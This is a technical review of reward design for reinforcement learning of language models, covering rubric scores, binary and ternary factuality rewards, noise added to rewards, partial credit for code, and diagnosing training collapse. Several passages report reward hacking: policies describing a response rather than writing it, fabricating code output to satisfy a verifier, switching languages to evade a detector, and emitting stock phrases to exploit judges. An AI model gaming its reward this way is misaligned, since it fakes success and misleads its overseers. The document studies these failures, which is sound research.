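If the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, a single criterion that a program can check gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. With ten criteria of equal weight, one wrong verdict changes the reward by only a tenth. If the judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, independently, the random error in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.095, or about one point on a ten-point scale. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a confident tone in the response may lead the judge to wrongly pass several criteria at once.

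A developer can also ask the judge to grade each criterion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. Ratings led to a better policy in 7 of 8 comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, but in only 3 of 8 with a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Ratings produced fewer ties and were more consistent when the judge repeated them, but with GPT-OSS-20B they were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. More accurate grades therefore don't always produce a better policy, perhaps because GRPO also needs the grades within a group to differ.

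Adding up points treats two criteria of equal weight as equally informative, even if nearly every response meets one of them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing in which every item has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. They use it to estimate a response's quality from which criteria it passes and fails. Averaged over four datasets, their method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO with summed rubric points. Using only the most informative half of the criteria gave a result within 0.1 points of GRPO with all of them.

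Rubrics don't prevent reward hacking. Early in the work on *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), policies sometimes learned to describe the requested response in general terms instead of writing it, because the description could satisfy the checklist.

### All correct, or not

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) reduce the judgement of factual accuracy to a binary reward. Their program retrieves web documents about the prompt, and a language model checks the whole response against them. The reward is 0 if anything in the response contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise. They compared this with VeriScore, which rewards the share of a response's claims that the documents support, and with a judge that graded overall quality from 0 to 10. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

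| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Judge, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

VeriScore reduced false claims almost as much in long answers, but it made general quality much worse. A policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or by replacing details with safe generalities. The quality judge had a different weakness, raising one example's grade by only 0.1 when Chen and colleagues corrected its factual error.

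The binary reward checks the whole response and requires that nothing in it be wrong. Its success doesn't come from having two levels alone, since turning VeriScore into a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 still reduced quality. Having the binary reward's checker grade factuality from 0 to 10 also worked less well, because the policy learned which styles the checker graded higher.

Requiring every claim to be correct encourages short answers. If each claim is wrong 5% of the time, independently, a response with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 60% of the time. In biographies, the trained policy cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This balance depends on the KL penalty. In one test, a coefficient of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented them. All-or-nothing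 rewards also leave more groups without any successful response. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that in 18% of its groups of eight responses, every response received a zero.

The binary reward gives "I don't know" a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained policy declined to answer 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. But without a KL penalty, a policy could get the full reward by declining every question.

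Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, place abstention between the other two outcomes, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In a GRPO group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, they get −0.30. The policy therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right. If p is the probability that an answer is correct and a is the reward for abstaining, answering pays when

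$$p-(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1+a}{2}$$

With a = 0, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. With a = 1, as in the binary reward of Chen and colleagues, the policy should not give any answer it is uncertain about.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The binary reward in the table gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

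| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| Ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

The third level halved the share of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Over four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 7.8 points. Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and found that 0 gave the best balance. However, they measured balance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the reward of 0.5 would beat the reward of 0 by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward for abstention depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

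The ternary reward can also make training collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked the answers with a simple rule-based check, the policy abstained on almost every question. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but almost none were correct, probably because the rule rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers, a policy that is always right gets an average reward of 0 for answering, the same as for "I don't know". Any doubt about an answer then makes abstaining the better choice.

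## When is a reward too coarse?

A reward with few levels can give the same score to responses that differ in quality, so the policy can't learn from those differences. Right-or-wrong rewards are the extreme case, and they usually provide no signal on a problem that the policy nearly always fails. Some researchers try to fix this by adding random noise to the reward. Others give partial credit, which, unlike noise, adds information about the responses.

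### Adding noise to a discrete reward

Wei and colleagues, who developed ReDit, tracked the size of the gradient while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. The gradient almost vanished at many steps and spiked at others. They attribute the vanishing to batches in which most rewards were equal, and the spikes to a few newly correct rollouts, which get disproportionately large advantages.

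ReDit adds an independent random number to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages:

$$\tilde r_i=r_i+\epsilon_i,\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\text{Uniform}(-a,\,a)\ \text{ or }\ \mathcal N(0,\,a^2/3)$$

The usual noise level is a = 0.05 for a reward of one point. The table gives accuracy in percent. ReDit's figures are from whichever kind of noise did better.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, 1,000 steps | ReDit, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 9,000 steps | ReDit, 9,000 steps |
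|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 39.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Geometry3K | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 44.7 |

The paper claims that ReDit matches GRPO in about a tenth of the steps and ends about 4% higher. The speedup holds on all three tests, but it means little on MATH, where GRPO gained almost nothing after step 1,000. The 4% gain is from MATH, and the gains on the other two tests were less than half as large.

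Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so they also trained two Llama models and a Mistral model. These models scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher on GSM8K than they did with GRPO, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

### What the noise does when all rewards are equal

Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and noise changes their rewards from 1 to 1.03, 0.99, 0.96 and 1.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.027, so the advantages become +1.10, −0.37, −1.46 and +0.73. These are as large as the advantages in a group with two correct and two wrong answers, but their signs are random. If we add the same noise to that mixed group, its advantages of +1 and −1 change by no more than 0.06.

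The random advantages average to zero for every response, so they make the update noisier but don't bias it. With a 90% success rate and groups of four, as in these experiments, 66% of groups have equal rewards, and ReDit produces a random update from each of them. The noise contains no information about which of four failures came closest to a solution. In audio engineering, dithering means adding noise before rounding, so that 7.3 becomes 7 about 70% of the time and 8 about 30%, and the average stays near 7.3. ReDit adds noise after the reward has been discretised, when that detail is already lost.

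Random movement might still help a policy explore, as Wei and colleagues suggest, but their results count against this as the main cause of ReDit's gains. When all the rewards in a group are equal, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the noise, so a noise level of 0.01 produces the same advantages as 0.05. But after 1,000 steps on GSM8K, normally distributed noise gave 86.0% at level 0.01, 86.4% at 0.02 and 89.0% at 0.05, compared with 85.7% without noise. ReDit also improved Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, by 1.6 points. Without that division, the random advantages in a group with equal rewards are only about 0.03 in size.

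Two other comparisons are hard to interpret. Dynamic sampling, which removes groups with equal rewards, reached 88.0% on GSM8K, slightly less than the 88.2% listed for GRPO. This suggests that those groups weren't holding training back. However, the GRPO figures in that comparison match the paper's figures for training with a reward model and differ from its main results, so they may be a copying error. Wei and colleagues also added noise to a reward model's continuous scores, with no clear effect. They conclude that ReDit works by smoothing discrete rewards, but small noise would also make little difference to scores that already vary by more than the noise.

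The published reward code suggests another explanation for GSM8K. One formatting term subtracts 0.001 points for each character after the closing answer tag. If all the rollouts in a group are correct and otherwise well formatted, GRPO scales this trivial difference up to a full-sized advantage. Noise of up to 0.1 points on the two-point correctness reward would hide the difference, while noise of 0.02 would hide less of it. Wei and colleagues didn't test this. A useful experiment would add noise only to groups with equal rewards in one run and only to mixed groups in another.

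The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the tables give no spread across repeated runs. Eight schedules for varying the noise over time finished between 89.5% and 91.8% on GSM8K. All of them beat GRPO, but the best and worst differ by 2.3 points, which is more than the basic method's gain of 1.7 points.

### Variance and the speed of learning

Wei and colleagues base their theory on Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, who study how far apart a reward model places the responses that a policy is likely to write. They measure this by the reward variance:

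$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

They prove that if the reward variance is low at the start, the policy needs a long time to improve by any fixed amount. The time is at least proportional to

$$\big(\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big)^{-1/3}$$

so a reward variance 1,000 times lower raises this minimum tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly.

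A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it gives its highest score to a good response.

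Their experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One reward model preserved the true ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards, which gave it a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models whose variances were as high as 0.630, although the one with the highest variance ranked only 66% of the policy's response pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall.

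These results show that rounding rewards can harm training. If rounding gives all the likely responses the same reward, the variance is zero and learning stops, even if the original rewards ranked the responses accurately. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would reverse a uniform compression of the gaps between rewards, but it can't restore gaps that rounding has removed.

They don't support ReDit, though. Wei and colleagues add the variance of the noise to the reward variance in the bound and conclude that training can be faster. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, and Wei and colleagues also prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With exact gradients, training would therefore follow the same path with or without noise. Lowering the minimum time also doesn't guarantee faster training. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with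 the variance of gradient estimates, which ReDit increases.

Extra variance is useful only if it separates responses of different quality. To see this, let u be true quality, and suppose that training changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. If f(u) is the average reward of responses with quality u, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb E[u]=\operatorname{Cov}(r,u)=\operatorname{Cov}(f(u),u)$$

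$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}(f(u))+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid u)\big]$$

The last term is the variance among equally good responses. It increases the total variance but not the improvement in quality. ReDit's noise belongs to this term, as do all the differences among the four equally good answers that scored from 7.0 to 7.3. Reward clustering is meant to remove this term without reducing the other one.

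A second experiment by Razin and colleagues illustrates this with public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But the true reward didn't rise more than it did with the other reward models, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

### Eight failures that aren't equal

A policy that solves a programming problem 1% of the time produces a correct program in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. In the other groups, a right-or-wrong reward gives every program 0, even though some may pass more tests than others. Suppose the problem has ten tests, and the eight programs in a group pass 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7 of them. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give the policy something to learn from.

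Developers can also choose how much partial credit to give. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, to give later tests more weight. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) appears to give 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share passed, though the printed conditions are unclear. The table compares the GRPO advantages, assuming that each program passes its tests in order before failing. In the last two columns, a fully correct program replaces one of the two programs that pass no tests.

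| Reward | Passes 2 tests, no success in group | Passes 7 tests, no success in group | Passes 7 tests, one success in group | Passes all 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Share of tests | −0.22 | +1.96 | +1.03 | +1.98 |
| Squared share | −0.46 | +2.32 | +0.77 | +2.33 |
| A tenth of the share | +0.33 | +1.16 | −0.22 | +2.62 |

If the program that passes seven tests is close to a full solution, the graded rewards are a clear improvement. But it may be a brute-force program that is too slow for the other three tests and can't be repaired, while a program that passes two has the right algorithm and one small bug. Rewarding the share of tests passed then moves the policy towards brute force and away from the better approach. Reducing the partial credit to a tenth avoids this only when the group also contains a success. Otherwise, GRPO enlarges the small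 differences again, and the brute-force program is still reinforced most strongly.

### Does partial credit improve programming?

The evidence for finer rewards is strongest where full success is very rare. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to repair software by comparing its patches with the developers' patches. One reward was the textual similarity between the two patches, from 0 to 1, and the other gave 1 only for an exact match. The model trained on similarity became better at repairs, while the average exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Exact matching is unusually strict, because a patch can fix the bug and still differ from the developers' patch.

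*WEAVE* (2026) found a similar problem with a reward based on tests. Each task combines several related code changes, and the model is rewarded only if it gets all of them right. Most rollouts scored zero, so training improved no measure by more than 0.7 points over the supervised starting model.

Partial credit did worse in ordinary competitive programming. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models, lists it among its unsuccessful approaches. Rewarding a 24-billion-parameter model for the share of tests it passed, over 250 steps of training, cut the amount of data discarded for lack of varied rewards to a third, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

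*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough comparison, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Model and algorithm | 1 attempt, all or nothing | 1 attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all or nothing | 16 attempts, share of tests |
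|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO, but the advantage disappeared. With 16 attempts, partial credit was worse in all four comparisons, so it may have narrowed the range of solutions the policy could find. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through training.

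Among groups whose partial rewards differed at all, 77.5% had three or more distinct values. To test whether training on this variation would move the model towards correct solutions, Li and colleagues made one small update on each of 392 problems where every rollout in the group had failed. They then measured whether the update made a known correct solution more likely. On average, it had almost no effect.

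They then had a language model sort the failed programs into those with fixable mistakes and those with an unsuitable approach. In 36.5% of the groups that contained both, the best-scoring unsuitable program passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time. In 57.4% of all groups, at least one unsuitable program had a positive advantage and at least one fixable program had a negative one. This is weaker evidence, because even a fairly good ranking of 16 rollouts will often contain one such pair. In the other 63.5% of groups with both kinds of program, the best fixable program did at least as well as the best unsuitable one, so the share of tests passed is still some guide to progress, though a weak one.

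Partial credit also changes what the policy is trained to do. A policy that passes 84% of the tests on every problem earns an average reward of 0.84. One that solves half of the problems completely and fails every test on the rest earns 0.5. The benchmarks count only fully solved problems, so the first policy scores 0% and the second 50%.

### When most of the tests already pass

Partial credit can cause collapse when a model repairs existing software, because most of a repository's tests check features that already work. Suppose 95 tests pass before any change, and 5 check the requested fix. A patch that does nothing scores 0.95. A patch that passes three of the new tests but breaks six old ones scores 0.92, so the policy learns to do nothing.

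In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to repair Python repositories over many steps of reading, editing and testing. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, training collapsed within 50 steps. Among patches that changed any test results, the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.7 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the share unchanged received 58% of the positive advantages.

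Their method, CodeLift, puts tests into one group if they pass and fail on exactly the same patches. If d_g is the fraction of distinct patches that fail test group g, the weight of that test group is

$$w_g=\frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

where patches with identical results count once. In the example, if the policy produced only those two patches, the 89 old tests that both pass would get no weight. The six broken tests would get a weight of 0.25 together, the three newly passing tests 0.25, and the two that both patches fail 0.5. Each patch would then score 0.25, so the policy would no longer prefer to do nothing.

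The full method also scores the state of the repository each time the model tests its own work, so useful early edits get credit even if later ones spoil them. The table shows the percentage of issues solved on the first attempt.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0 | 12.2 |
| All or nothing | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Harmonic mean of old-test and new-test shares | 34.5 | 16.9 |
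| CodeLift, final patches only | 35.8 | 19.9 |
| CodeLift, full method | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Partial credit with reweighted tests beat all-or-nothing rewards by 1.2 points on the first benchmark and 3.3 on the second. Most of the remaining gain on the first benchmark came from scoring intermediate states. Xu and colleagues used the same random seed for every training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All-or-nothing rewards still gave 47.9% of groups a usable signal, compared with 75.1% for CodeLift, which helps explain why they remained competitive.

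Penalties for breaking old tests still have a purpose. When *WEAVE* removed its penalty, the rate of broken tests rose from 1.8% to 4.7%.

### How many levels to use

Whether a reward is too coarse depends first on how large the scorer's errors are compared with the real differences in quality. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and two responses differ in quality by a fifth of the errors' standard deviation, the scorer ranks them correctly just 56% of the time, and finer levels add almost nothing but noise. Levels should also be far enough apart to hide any persistent errors the developer knows about.

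The success rate determines how much a coarse reward loses, so partial credit can help most on problems that the policy rarely solves. It usually helps less as the policy improves, though the two-stage test by Li and colleagues suggests that switching rewards does not help if the all-or-nothing reward worked from the start.

Partial credit also has to be hard to earn without making progress. A developer can sample failed rollouts and check whether the higher-scoring ones are closer to a solution. If many aren't, partial credit should be small compared with the reward for full success. The algorithm also shouldn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that would undo the reduction whenever every rollout in the group fails.

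## How can one tell whether the reward caused a collapse?

Training can collapse for reasons other than the reward, such as optimiser steps that are too large, a mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them, or out-of-date rollouts. Changing the reward can't fix these failures. As *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, different causes can produce similar changes in reward or entropy, so spotting the change doesn't show which component to fix.

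### Correct answers that become less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the final answer. With ordinary GRPO, all four Qwen2.5 models collapsed within 300 steps.

In the main example, the reward rose while the probability of correct responses stayed flat until about step 60, then fell slowly until step 120. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradient surged and the reward began to decline. Entropy also climbed steeply before the collapse. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so a developer watching only those would have missed the problem.

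This happens partly because GRPO penalises every token of a failed response, including a sensible first search. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct one. This overlap can't explain the fall by itself, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If every correct response begins with a certain search, the advantages of all the responses that begin that way add up to at least zero. But Deng and colleagues prove that penalising wrong responses can still make the correct ones less likely if the policy gives the wrong responses a low probability, which enlarges their gradients, and represents them internally much like the correct ones. The drop in the probability of correct responses then makes the next update worse.

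Their remedy leaves the reward alone. It penalises the policy when a response with a zero or positive advantage becomes less likely. For the tokens y_k of one search or answer, the penalty is proportional to

$$\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k)-\log\pi(y_k)\big)$$

and it applies only if the search or answer as a whole has become less likely. With λ = 0.01, collapse came at about step 220 instead of step 200. With λ = 0.2, it didn't happen.

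Once training was stable, the plain outcome reward was enough for the 7-billion-parameter base model to average 48.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse and 43.9% for Tree-GRPO, the strongest competing method with denser rewards. The result was less clear for the 3-billion-parameter base model, which averaged 36.0% with the basic penalty, below Tree-GRPO's 42.4%. It exceeded Tree-GRPO, at 44.0%, only with a weaker penalty on the final answer, which encouraged more searching.

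One can't identify the cause from the choice of algorithm either. In Fu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, the sudden breakdowns occurred with algorithms that train a critic, and PAR made less difference under GRPO. With search agents, however, GRPO collapses while PPO is comparatively stable.

### Samplers, trainers and stale rollouts

Large training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they do the arithmetic differently. Many systems also let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by running the trainer with the sampler's weights:

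$$\log\frac{\pi^{\text{trainer}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{trainer}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{trainer}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{stale weights}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{trainer}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{numerical difference}}$$

The usual correction weights the samples by such a ratio. It becomes unreliable when a few samples carry most of the weight, which the effective sample size measures. For n samples with weights w_i, it is this fraction of n:

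$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If seven samples have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is 0.40 of the number of samples. On Qwen3-1.7B, the correction failed at the step where this fraction fell below one half.

Numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer can cause a collapse even when the reward is not at fault. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a version in which the two agreed, and identified the mismatch alone as a significant trigger. According to *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), a growing mismatch is often the earliest sign of collapse, appearing before changes in entropy or gradient size. An average over tokens may hide the mismatch, though. *Rethinking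 Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the mismatch is far larger for some tokens than for most.

A growing mismatch between sampler and trainer can also be a symptom. *Beyond Precision* (2026) shows that the mismatch changes as the policy does, and recommends adjusting the learning rate. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps, while its validation reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Agreement between sampler and trainer fell below 0.95 at step 21, eight steps before the engineers stopped the run. They could rule out failures in setting up the test environments as the cause, because those came more than ten steps after the collapse. They couldn't tell whether the disagreement had contributed to the collapse or only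 reflected how far the policy had moved.

### Late collapse with fresh rollouts

Stale rollouts can't explain every late collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic task with GRPO. When they made one update per batch of fresh rollouts, the reward rose at first, but training collapsed within 800 steps. Training remained stable when they made two updates per batch.

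More updates per batch helped because PPO's clipping acts only when a token's probability has changed since sampling. With a single update per batch, the ratio ρ is always 1, so clipping never restrains the policy. With a KL penalty added at a coefficient of 0.001, the reward still crashed to zero around step 900. Dropping the responses to which the policy assigned the highest probability kept training stable with the same reward. Zhang and colleagues tested only one KL coefficient and models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their sampler and trainer also differed numerically, so the training they call "fully on-policy" was only approximately so.

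The optimiser can also start an entropy collapse, which appears in the logs as falling entropy and more zero-variance groups. In *Scaling Up RL*, a higher sampling temperature only delayed the collapse. When validation scores declined towards the end of the first training stage, the researchers reset the reference policy and the optimiser's state. The scores improved again with the same reward and data, so the reward probably wasn't the main cause of the decline. Later, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. This time the researchers changed the reward to penalise unfinished responses, and length fell modestly.

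### Corrupting the reward on purpose

The best evidence that the reward can cause a collapse comes from experiments that change only the reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact checker. They built errors into a second verifier, trained the models on its rewards, and scored the same rollouts with both the checker and the faulty verifier. With an error-free verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

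| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

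The two words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues compute advantages A* from the exact checker and average them over the set S of responses that contain the pattern:

$$C=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i^*$$

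Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so each has an advantage of +1 or −1. If one correct and two wrong responses contain the pattern, C is −1/3, and rewarding the pattern works against the task. Common patterns with a negative C caused collapse, while rare ones usually disappeared during training.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it led to worse results. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate near 100%, but it only delayed learning. Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by repeating English words, which the language detector misclassified.

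### How much random noise is tolerable?

Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong one's by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of GRPO, that training still moves towards the right answers as long as J is positive, though at J = 0.5 it takes roughly twice as many steps. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative, it learns the wrong answers.

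Real runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained without clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss that seemed to come from noise was due to the optimiser.

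False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, the programming experiments in *Rate or Fate?* ended at 14.6 when most errors were false positives and at 16.0 when most were false negatives. Without errors, they ended at 20.8. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be one reason. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time. A 20% rate of either error alone gives J = 0.8, but false positives raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.30 to 0.45, while false negatives lower it to 0.27. In a large group, the expected difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is then 53% of its error-free size with false positives and 88% with false negatives. The two figures swap on a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, so which type of error does more harm should depend on the policy's success rate.

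False positives do the most harm when the policy can learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, the leaks raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. Model judges are easier to exploit. With one judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

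### Why did some models seem to learn from wrong answers?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang attribute this mainly to mislabelled data, which they removed before their own runs. With the cleaned dataset, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. They found a similar loss with real mistakes. In a sample of 600 database questions, 62% had faulty reference answers, and training on the originals gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected versions.

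Mislabelling can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also used random rewards, which have no reference answers to mislabel, and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The base model probably matters. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. When given 60% of a MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them in training. Gupta and Joshi treat the explanation as unsettled, because other studies point to clipping or to the strength of the base model. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

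How much noise is tolerable also differs between tasks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen tolerated up to 70% of such labels in mathematics and science, but performance declined at 50% on graph problems, as it did for Llama. Zhu and Kang found less tolerance, although they also used the model's own mistakes.

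Part of the disagreement is about different kinds of error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the false positive and false negative rates separately and correct the updates for them. Their correction helped with both artificial and real verifier errors but failed on the wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's work, where the errors depend on the question.

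### A diagnostic order

The evidence supports checking the reward with data the run has already produced before starting new runs. Researchers have used each of the following steps, but no study reviewed here tests the whole sequence.

The first step is to compare the training reward with quality on held-out prompts, as measured by a scorer that training doesn't use.

| Training reward | Trusted measure of quality | Where to look first |
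|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Exploits of the scorer |
| Reaches its maximum | Levels off too low | A scorer that accepts too much |
| Falls | Falls | Optimiser, sampler and stale rollouts |

The first two patterns come from controlled experiments. The third is weaker evidence, because the optimisation can break down after reward hacking, as it did in some of Fu and colleagues' runs. The earlier part of the curves should show whether this happened. Held-out prompts alone aren't enough to detect reward hacking if the same flawed scorer grades them.

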